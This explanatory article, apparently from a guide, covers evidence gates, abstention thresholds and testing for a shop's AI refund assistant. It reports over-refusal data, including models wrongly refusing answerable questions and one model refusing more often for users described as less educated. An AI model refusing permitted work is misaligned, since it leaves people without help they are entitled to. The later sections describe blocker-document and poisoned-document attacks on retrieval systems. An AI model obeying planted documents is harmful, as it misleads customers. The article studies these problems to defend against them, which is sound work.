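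Next, the shop lists the requirements for each consequential action. Requiring a read before a write is a crude rule that needs no policy document. For example, a coding agent's editing tool can record which version of each file the agent has read, and reject an edit to any file that the agent hasn't read or that has changed since the agent read it. Applied to refunds, the rule would block an agent that had looked up only C1 from refunding C2. It wouldn't check whether C2 is a duplicate, so the shop has to add that requirement from its own policy.

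Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows, has a Policies component that helps with this step. *Policies (Beta)* describes how it uses ToolGuard to turn rules written in ordinary language into guard code. In the walkthrough, a clinic gives a discount to Gold members, much like the example in *Near-Miss*. The developer can read and edit the generated code. The guard runs before any tool call, but only after the developer has approved the code and switched the guard on.

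Requirements should specify facts rather than tools, because an agent can often learn the same fact in several ways. When Rabinovich and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex write code to find skipped checks, the code missed lookups the agents had made, and more than half of its alarms were false. A gate with that fault would keep blocking agents that had already made the required checks.

The ledger should record where each fact came from. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't unlock a payment by writing that the customer has approved it. A customer's message is good evidence for only some facts. It can establish that the customer wants the refund, but the purchase date has to come from the shop's records. Facts that change quickly still need a live lookup just before the action.

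The gate's rules should state what permits an action, so that the default stays fail-safe. "Refund only if the charge is eligible" blocks the refund when the ledger contains nothing about eligibility, but "Don't refund if the charge is ineligible" lets it through. Yu and colleagues' compiler favours the first form for authorisation and confirmation. The call should also stay blocked if the gate crashes or times out.

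Finally, a blocked call should return a reason that the agent can act on, such as "No evidence that C2 is a duplicate. List the charges for this order." Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a checkpoint before each call that distinguishes three kinds of gap, each with its own response:

| Gap | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The refund call has no charge number | Ask the customer for the charge number |
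| Verification | The refund tool returned an unclear result | Pause and check whether the refund went through |
| Authority | The customer hasn't approved this exact refund | Ask for approval before acting |

If the agent can't close the gap, the case goes to staff along with the ledger, which saves them from repeating the searches.

The unclear result needs the most care, because an agent that retries without checking may refund the customer twice. Yu and colleagues' gate allows only one attempt per approval, so a retry needs a new approval. The shop should also require the agent to look up C2's current status before retrying, since the customer may not know whether the first refund went through.

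## Setting thresholds and testing that the default holds

Some of the shop's checks, such as a relevance floor or a sufficiency check, return a score, and the shop must set the minimum score for sending an answer. The shop must then test whether the finished system stops when evidence is missing, because a badly built test can make a useless check look nearly perfect.

### From a score to a decision

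We can measure the effect of a cut-off by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose the shop marks ten past answers about its returns policy and sorts them by score. Each row below gives both numbers for a cut-off at that row's score, which means the system sends that answer and every one above it.

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
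| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.84 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.79 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.71 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.45 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

A risk-coverage curve plots these pairs, with coverage on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis. Here the curve stays at zero for the first three answers, rises to 25% at the fourth, falls to 14% at the seventh and ends at 30%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this relationship the risk-coverage trade-off and worked out the best possible trade-off in some idealised settings.

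With an error limit of 15%, the shop would set the cut-off at 0.71 and answer seven questions in ten. With a limit of 10%, it would have to raise the cut-off to 0.91 and answer only three. The whole difference is due to the confident wrong answer at 0.88. If that answer had been right, the shop could also have answered seven under the stricter limit.

The shop could instead fix the coverage and minimize the error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both approaches. Fixing the coverage suits a shop whose staff can take over only a limited number of conversations a day, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate.

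An error limit is also looser than the correctness threshold the shop derived from its refund figures, because the limit applies to the average of all the answers sent, while the threshold applies to each one. If 90 answers are certain to be correct and 10 are coin flips, the expected error rate is only 5%, but the threshold would rule out all ten coin flips.

### Choosing the cut-off from a sample

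A system that gets one of seven answers wrong has an observed error rate of 14%, but with so few answers the true rate could be as high as 52% at 95% confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore looked for a rule that answers as often as possible while keeping the true risk below a target with high probability. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the idea to language models.

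Before seeing any results, the operator chooses an error limit α, a small probability δ that the method may fail, and K candidate cut-offs. For each candidate, the method counts how many answers the system would give on a held-out sample (n) and how many of those are wrong (k). It calculates an upper limit B, the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would occur with probability δ/K. Dividing by K corrects for the greater chance that a cut-off passes by luck when many are tried. The method picks the candidate with the highest coverage for which B ≤ α. If no candidate qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

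On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time when it answered everything. With a 5% limit on the error rate, it answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong. An older model, Vicuna-7B, couldn't meet the limit in 99 of 100 random splits of the data. In the remaining split, the method found a cut-off, but the error rate on new questions was 5.7%, above the limit. A team that kept drawing new samples until one passed would end up with a cut-off like that.

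These experiments used δ in place of δ/K, so the formal guarantee is less secure for the reported results than for the method as stated. The definition of an error matters more for a system that refuses by default. Dong and Shinnou compared each answer with a reference, so a lucky guess counted as correct. Their method lets the operator choose another criterion, and the shop should count every unsupported answer as an error, even if it is true.

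### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods set a cut-off by ranking. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide when a model should abstain. Suppose the shop sorts 99 past questions by how uncertain the model was, lowest first, and puts the cut-off at the 80th. A new question of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions, so it has an 80% chance of landing at or below the cut-off and getting an answer. The uncertainty scores of the correct answers then give a lower bound on the share of sent answers that are right.

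The bound doesn't make that share high. Xu and colleagues' method did better on this measure than the others they compared, but it still averaged only 75% correct among the questions it answered across six datasets.

A reviewer should also check which error rate the guarantee limits. Some methods limit the probability that the system answers *and* is wrong. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong meets a 5% limit on this probability, although customers can't rely on its answers. Xu and colleagues target the error rate among the answers given, which is more useful.

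Either way, the guarantee applies to the average error rate. If 90% of the shop's answers have an error rate of 2% and the other 10%, which are in Spanish, have an error rate of 32%, the average is 5%. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new questions come from the same mix as the old ones and pass through the same system. A new refund policy or a holiday rush can break that assumption.

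A threshold can also stop working when the company changes how it runs the model. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models with a method that returns a set of candidate answers, which should contain the right one 90% of the time. They kept the questions and the trained models the same and varied only quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory) and temperature (how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens). In one deployed configuration, on a hard multiple-choice test, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the threshold was set on that same configuration. When it was set on one of the others, they contained the right answer 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

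The damage varied a lot between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets more cautious than necessary. An operator that can't control the configuration could calibrate for each possible configuration and use the most cautious cut-off, but the output would be less useful.

### How much a cut-off helps in scientific reasoning

No threshold works if the confidence score doesn't separate good answers from bad. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested a system for scientific claims and biomedical questions. A language model breaks each claim into conditions, and a separate entailment model compares each condition with the evidence. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition, so one well-supported condition can make the system confident about a claim whose other conditions have no support.

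The results on PubMedQA, where the system answers yes, no or maybe from a research abstract, give the share of wrong answers at three levels of coverage:

| Model | Answers everything | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
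| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

Abstaining on the least confident fifth of the questions (80% coverage) made the remaining answers slightly worse for all six models. Abdaljalil and colleagues nonetheless conclude that abstention sharply reduces error at moderate coverage. Their average error across all coverage levels is lower than the error at full coverage, so the confidence score must help once the system abstains on far more than a fifth of the questions.

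The system looks better on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where GPT-5.2's error fell from 60.5% to 50.6% at 80% coverage. But when the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system defaulted to "not enough information" and scored 100%, which is possible only if every claim in the test carried that label. So the SciFact figures can't measure how the cut-off affects claims that have good evidence. Scoring a dummy system that always refuses would have exposed this with almost no work.

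### Taking the evidence away

The most direct test of a refusal default is to remove evidence systematically, which Abdaljalil and colleagues left for later work. The tester takes questions that the system answers correctly, removes the evidence and checks whether the system declines to answer. If the system could not answer a question to begin with, it might refuse because the question was too hard, not because evidence was missing. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) builds pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions by deleting one example from a solvable language puzzle. In older benchmarks such as SQuAD 2.0, the unanswerable questions have no answerable counterparts, so the two groups can differ in ways other than whether the evidence is present.

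The tester has to record whether the system answered, because checking only for right answers misses cases where it answers correctly without evidence. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, give the example of an American travel guide that has lost its sentence about driving on the right. A model asked which side to drive on may still answer "the right" from memory. On one benchmark, they took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the text with the official unanswerable version. Depending on the model, it still gave the same correct answer to 18% to 22% of the questions.

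Any edit can change a model's behavior, so each test that removes evidence also needs a control in which the tester deletes the same amount of irrelevant text. Lei and Liu make the two deletions exactly the same length. If the system refuses in both cases, the edit itself is probably causing the refusals, not the missing evidence.

The tester must also make sure that no other passage supports the answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) remove the supporting passage along with every other passage from the same section of a legal handbook, then fill the space with passages from elsewhere. This gets rid of the evidence reliably, but it also clears away some of the near misses that make real searches dangerous. The shop should leave the record of C1 in place for some of its tests:

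| Version of the C2 question | Right behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Record of C2 present | Answer |
| Record of C2 present, an irrelevant record deleted | Answer |
| Record of C2 present among several irrelevant records | Answer |
| Record of C2 deleted, record of C1 present | Refuse |
| Record of C2 deleted, customer states that C2 is an eligible duplicate | Refuse |

The number of records should stay the same across conditions wherever possible, or the system could learn to refuse whenever it sees fewer than usual. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, for example, gives the model five passages in every condition.

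The last row matters because deleting information leaves an obvious gap, which a false statement can fill. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school mathematics problems. Four models flagged the lack of support 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise gave them something to calculate with, such as an invented price. Nobody had told the models to reject such premises, so some may just have been reasoning from what the question assumed.

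Madiraju also found that models grade this kind of test poorly. When asked whether an answer followed, they passed 78% to 99% of solutions that were missing a necessary step.

### The clinical timeline study

Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, ran an evidence-removal test on 1,000 synthetic patient notes. Each gate had to classify a diagnosis as coming before, after or at the same time as the start of treatment, or abstain. One gate was a small classifier trained on altered notes, and another was a general language model, Mistral Small 3.2, given instructions but no special training. A third, the "hard gate", abstained whenever too few words in the note scored as evidence.

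| Gate | Answered intact notes | Abstained on altered notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained classifier | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Language model | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Hard gate | 4.0% | Not reported |

The hard gate abstained on 96% of the intact notes because of a labelling fault. Andrew had marked the evidence before a language model reworded the notes, and none of the marked passages matched the new wording. As a result, the training data contained no words labelled as evidence.

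The classifier's 99% is misleading too, because every altered note included a statement that something was missing. Half of the altered notes were the same text, which stated that the documentation didn't specify the timing. Many of the others were intact notes with an added sentence stating that the timing cue had been omitted. For 89 notes, that sentence was the only change. The classifier answered all 89 before the sentence was added and three afterward, although the evidence was still there.

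Andrew then had a language model delete the timing information from some copies of the notes without marking the deletion, and lightly reword other copies while keeping that information. The classifier abstained on none of the 81 silently altered notes, and its accuracy on them fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. Light rewording lowered its accuracy by about 9 points on a similar set, so the editing explains part of the fall, but not why the gate never abstained.

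The language model, which had looked worse on both measures, answered far fewer notes when no detectable hint of the timing was left. The share it answered fell from 75.6% to 27.7%, while rewording alone left the share at about 72%. Some of the drop comes from how Andrew chose the notes, since the same model edited them and an edited note entered this group only if that model could no longer work out the timing. When a hint survived, the gate answered about as often as before but was right only 38.4% of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common label.

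Tests that remove evidence should therefore use the same input the live system would produce if that evidence were missing. The shop's program adds a "no match" line when the lookup for C2 fails, so tests of that failure should include the line. If someone deletes a page of the returns policy, the input contains no notice that the page is missing, so the shop also needs tests that remove the page without adding a notice.

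### How many trials, and how many mistaken refusals

Suppose the shop runs 300 removal tests and the system refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a system completes about 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If one trial fails, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 trials instead of about 300.

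The trials also have to differ from one another, so Andrew's 1,000 copies of one text count as a single trial. In a separate test of stability, Andrew's study required 99% reliability at a stricter confidence level but used only 100 variations of each note. Even if all 100 had passed, that would have established at most 94.8% reliability. Establishing 99% would have taken 528 variations.

The usefulness of a gate also depends on how often evidence is missing in real use. Suppose 10% of 10,000 questions lack evidence, and the gate catches 99% of those while wrongly stopping 5% of the rest:

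| | Evidence present | Evidence missing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered | 8,550 | 10 | 8,560 |
| Refused | 450 | 990 | 1,440 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Ten unsupported answers get through, and 450 of the 1,440 refusals, or 31%, are mistaken. If only 1% of questions lacked evidence, the same gate would let through one unsupported answer, and 495 of its 594 refusals, or 83%, would be mistaken. In a test set where half the questions lack evidence, only about 5% of refusals would be mistaken, so the shop would greatly underestimate the share it will see in real use. The two error rates carry over from a balanced test to real use if the questions are similar, but the share of refusals that are mistaken changes with how many questions lack evidence.

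### Acceptance criteria

Before the shop's assistant goes live, a reviewer can require the following.

- The shop reports two error rates, with the counts behind them: how often the system answers when evidence is missing, and how often it refuses when evidence is sufficient. It does this separately for each subject, language and customer group. Each group needs enough trials of its own, since no failures in 20 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of 14%. Andrew's classifier shows how much an average can hide. After silent removal, its accuracy was 75% for one timing relation and 43% for another.

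- The results beat those of two dummy systems, one that always answers and one that always refuses, on a score that uses the shop's own costs. The test set has to contain both answerable and unanswerable questions.

- Every component failure ends in a refusal with a recorded reason. The tester disconnects the database, makes each checker time out and has the search return an empty list. An empty result needs particular care. In another of Andrew's experiments, a compressed patient record that kept only the two latest mentions of each item returned nothing for 53.4% of queries, with no sign that anything was wrong. A reader could take the blank to mean that the patient had no active diagnosis.

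- The tests run on the whole system in the format that customers and other programs will receive, because a required field can undo a refusal that works in prose. For an agent, they include paired tasks in which one small change makes acting wrong.

- The shop repeats the tests after any change to the model, the prompt, the search, the output form or the settings that run the model, and recalculates its cut-offs. Small changes can matter. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding one example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led 13 models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. In 76% of those cases, the earlier answer had been reasonably good. Until the new version passes both halves of the test, the shop keeps the old one in service.

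## What refusing costs, and how it can be abused

A system can meet all of these criteria and still harm its operator more than it helps. It withholds some correct answers and drives some users away, and its refusals may mainly affect particular groups of people. A competing system that answers everything avoids these problems, at least at first.

### Right answers that never go out

In the example of 1,000 questions, the model guessed right on 40 of the 200 questions without evidence, and the gate withheld all 40 answers. With a stronger model, the gate would withhold more right answers. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested search agents on 557 questions that Wikipedia can answer, using a searchable copy with the relevant articles removed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory, even when the search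 tool reported that it had found nothing reliable.

A strict evidence rule would discard those answers as well as the wrong ones, which made up about 43%. If abstaining carries no penalty, the rule is worthwhile once a wrong answer loses more than 0.9 times what a right one gains. If each abstention loses half a point, that threshold rises to about 1.8. The automatic scoring probably marked some right answers wrong, so the true thresholds are higher. The shop would lose far less from the rule, because these answers concerned public facts and the status of charge C2 is not public.

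The system also refuses some questions it has the evidence to answer, because automatic checks make mistakes. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several ways of detecting a failed search. A strict language-model judge refused 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in their two sets, but also 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. A check of the search scores that needs little compute, tuned to refuse wrongly no more than 5% of the time, caught only 16% and 37% of the unanswerable ones.

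Some models refuse too often even without a gate. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of invented answers when it answered, but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions.

### Users who leave and users who try again

A refusal can end the conversation. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used public chat logs to measure how often this happens. Because software picks a model's tokens partly at random, the same model may refuse one user's request and answer another's nearly identical one. Comparing what the two users did next is therefore much like running an experiment.

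A refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in seven of the thirteen combinations of model and chat log that had enough data for a precise estimate. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered users would have exaggerated the loss, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, Koala-13b, the gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment.

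The models Kireyev studied are old, and the study covered only requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, so most of the refusals were probably safety refusals. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot, which is closer to the shop's situation. In that study, about 45% of the customers who gave up on the chatbot for good did so after a single failure to make progress.

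Other users respond to a refusal by trying again. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) looked at people using chatbots to write stories on sensitive subjects. It found that 17% of prompts sent after a refusal repeated the previous prompt, compared with 8% after other replies. About 36% of the repeats got past the refusal, and they worked far more often in a new conversation than in the same one.

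Someone can get past any refusal that depends on a model's judgement by asking repeatedly. If a checker wrongly passes an unsupported answer 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of getting one through. But a lookup for C2 fails however many times someone asks, because there is no record of it.

### The commercial objection

In the thousand-question example, a rival assistant that always answers gives 800 right answers, compared with the careful assistant's 760. It also gives 160 more wrong answers, but these look just like right ones, so some customers will never notice the errors.

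The company's own staff face the same incentive. tianpan.co's *Abstention as a Routing Decision* argues that a refusal draws an immediate complaint while a wrong answer may go unnoticed for weeks, so teams gradually adjust their prompts to make the assistant abstain less. An essay in Live Science predicts that users would soon abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Refusals can also hurt a model's standing in public rankings. Kireyev cites a study of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. In that study, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%.

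The 30% figure is weak evidence because it comes from an analysis of uncertain facts in training data, which didn't measure what people ask or how often a search would find the answer.

In a more direct comparison, Nahar and colleagues had 599 people each rate 18 replies from a simulated assistant on a scale from 1 to 5. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then invented answers, then refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. On average, they rated answers about 1.9 points above refusals, but correct answers only about 0.75 points above invented ones. Yet their overall rating of the assistant didn't clearly depend on whether it refused zero, two or four times.

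Participants didn't consider the remaining answers more accurate when the assistant sometimes refused. They were right, because half of the answers were wrong in every version. An assistant whose refusals removed errors might earn more trust, but this experiment couldn't test that. The participants also had nothing at stake, unlike a customer waiting for a refund.

Other evidence suggests that wrong answers annoy people at least as much as refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users gave feedback on poor answers more than on refusals, but refusals made up less than 3% of replies. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chat assistant users, the most common frustrations were hallucination (22.4%) and content filtering (15.3%).

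None of these studies tracked whether users left after a wrong answer. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), an economic model, assumes that users notice every hallucination and leave for good, which gives providers a reason to spend effort on checking. The Live Science essay assumes that users leave because of refusals, and both conclusions depend heavily on these assumptions.

The objection is strongest for general assistants, because users can switch to another one in seconds and most of the harm from errors falls on them. It is weaker for the shop, because its customers can't take a question about charge C2 to another shop's assistant, and the shop is itself harmed by many of its wrong answers.

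### Who gets refused

The average effect of abstaining can hide large differences between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers that abstain when their confidence falls below a cut-off. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a task that involved recognising hair colour in photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

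If a classifier relies on a shortcut that fails for one group, it can be confidently wrong about many of that group's members, and abstaining below a confidence cut-off won't remove those errors. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate for all of them. That training required group labels, which a company may not have.

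Later studies found large gaps between groups in some systems and small ones in others. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), the false negative rates of a system that predicted income differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups. The gap halved when the system also abstained on predictions that were likely to be unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes a system that predicts how pupils will answer questions. It abstained at nearly the same rate for each gender, between 19% and 22%, but more often for older pupils than for younger ones.

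Choosing a different confidence score may not solve the problem. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that groups receive equal coverage at every cut-off only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. In the paper's tests on image models, the effect of changing the score depended on the dataset.

Equal error rates don't guarantee equal service. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes a separate error limit for each group, but warns that groups for which the model makes more errors will then get fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how this can leave some groups with fast, AI-assisted decisions while others rely on people working without AI.

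A language model may also refuse because of who seems to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, and 3.61% when there was no biography. One refusal described the terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. All three models are now old, and the biographies exaggerated the users' traits.

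A lookup by charge number gives the same result no matter who asks, but it can only find charges the shop has recorded. If payments from one country often fail to reach the database, customers there will get more refusals. The shop would see this if it compared refusal rates between groups.

### Leaving the check to the user

People may be less willing to doubt an answer once they have seen it, so a shop that answers every question to avoid these drawbacks may not be able to rely on a note asking customers to check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline. Some had access to advice from an AI model that nearly always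 got these questions wrong.

In some versions, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often they declined to answer:

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
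| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people with AI advice got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. So the advice replaced answers that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI advice and 29.6 for those who had none.

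Payment made people consult the AI less and improved their accuracy when they had access to it, but it didn't restore their willingness to decline. Under this payment rule, guessing makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent.

These results suggest that a request to check the answer is a poor substitute for a gate. They don't show what happens when the advice is usually right and following it would often be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose an unreliable model, and newer models got most of the questions right. The payments were small, and nobody recorded whether participants looked for answers elsewhere. The experiments also had no version in which the AI declined to answer, so they don't show that a refusing assistant would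 make people more willing to admit ignorance.

People also do poorly when software asks them to approve its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

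Hyrax.dev reports that in Anthropic's tests, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is large. The shop should ask customers to confirm only what they know best, such as which charge they mean.

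### What should follow a refusal

A customer who mistyped a payment number can correct it if the reply is "I found no payment under C2. Your account shows one charge, C1, for $49.99. Is that the one you mean?", but "I can't help with that" gives them nothing to do next. The program should write the reason based on the check that failed, rather than leave it to the model, because *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models' own reasons for refusing were sometimes wrong.

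In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, explaining refusals helped less when there were more of them. Adding a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when 2 of the 18 replies were refusals. With 4 refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance.

Repeating the same words also makes things worse. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or gives up while the chatbot repeats itself. Users may react better to the supported part of an answer than to no answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of safety refusals, found that users reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial help.

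The missing item should determine what happens next. tianpan.co suggests four routes, which the shop could use as follows:

| What is missing | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| A detail only the customer has, such as the charge number | Ask the customer |
| A passage that the first search may have missed | Search again, up to a fixed limit |
| A judgement too difficult for a small model | Try a stronger model |
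| A payment record that should exist but doesn't | Pass the case to staff |

A stronger model's answer has to pass the same check, because that model may rely more on memory. When Chandradevan and colleagues' search tool reported finding nothing reliable, average abstention rose from 24% to 84% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Another agent, Search-R1, almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning described findings that no search had returned.

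Repeating a search has a similar risk. Xie and colleagues found that abstention worsened most when earlier questions in the conversation were answerable, so starting the new search without the old conversation may be safer.

A poor handover to staff can make refusals expensive. Suppose the assistant sends customers to a phone queue without passing on what it searched for and what is missing. Customers have to start again, staff repeat the searches, and each refusal costs the shop $15 instead of $2. In the thousand-question example, the 200 refusals now cost $3,000, and the assistant goes from earning the shop $1,200 to losing it $1,400.

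A manager who sees that bill may switch the gate off. The assistant would then guess on those 200 questions and get 160 wrong, which at $36 each would cost $5,760, nearly double the bill with the gate on. But $3,200 of that is the value of customers who leave, and the company may not connect their departure with the assistant. The manager would then see a cost of only $2,560 and could conclude that turning off the gate saved money.

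Some users of Claude Code have done much the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people grew tired of constant requests for approval, and that a single setting let them turn off every request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, asking for approval by default also prevented people from leaving a long task to run by itself. Anthropic responded by having a classifier review most actions, which reduced the interruptions while keeping a check in place.

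### Causing refusals on purpose

An attacker can try to make a system refuse by making its evidence look inadequate. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that adding one "blocker" document to a collection can stop a system from answering a particular question. The attacker doesn't need to see the other documents or know which model the system uses. The system's search returned the blockers for more than 97% of the targeted questions and never for unrelated ones. The system then replied as though it lacked the information or the answer was unsafe. A business could use this to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, or an employee could use it to hide complaints.

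This weakens one argument for refusing by default. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people's complaints to reveal wrongful refusals. But a customer told that the shop has no information can't tell that it does, and the reply contains no false claim to check. Models that scored higher on existing safety measures tended to be more vulnerable, partly because attackers can exploit their readiness to decline. Shafran and colleagues tested defences such as filtering out unnatural text, rewording the question and giving the model more documents.

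Strict rules about contradictions can make the problem worse. If the gate refuses whenever two documents disagree, anyone who can add a document can block an answer by contradicting it.

### False evidence that passes the gate

An attacker may instead want the system to give a false answer. *RAGuard* (2026) cites research in which a handful of poisoned documents (false ones planted for the system to find) misled large models with high success rates. A gate may not stop these documents. Suppose someone plants a page stating that the shop refunds worn jackets for a year. The page answers the customer's question, contains the quotation and supports the claim, so the customer gets a false answer with a citation.

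RAGuard defends against poisoned documents by training the search to rank them lower, then having the model answer again with each retrieved document removed in turn to see how much the answer depends on it. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence that looks for suspicious groups of documents. This defence reduced successful attacks on six language models, but it works less well when the search returns only a few poisoned documents, and it may discard legitimate documents because they agree closely.

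That last problem also affects corroboration (requiring several sources to support a claim), because the text alone may not show whether pages that agree are independent.

The shop therefore needs to record who wrote each document, where it came from and who can change it. It can then let only its own policy pages support or contradict a claim about refunds, so that a customer review can neither justify a refund nor block one. For claims that rely on outside sources, the gate can require two sources with different owners and count copies as one. An attacker would then have to control more sources, but the system would also refuse more often when only one good source exists.

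Alarms on refusal rates can catch some of the attacks that get through, provided each alarm covers a small enough category. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions a month and refuses 2,000 of them. If a blocker makes the assistant refuse 50 questions about one product that it used to answer, the overall refusal rate rises only from 20% to 20.5%, but the rate for that product could jump from almost zero to 100%. The shop can also ask the live system a fixed set of answerable questions every day and investigate any refusal. A sudden fall in refusals needs investigating too, because someone may have planted documents or switched off a check.

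A gate moves trust from the model to the evidence store. If the system treats a payment record as proof, anyone who can create or edit one may be able to get a refund without deceiving the model. The shop should therefore control and log changes to those records as carefully as it controls payments.
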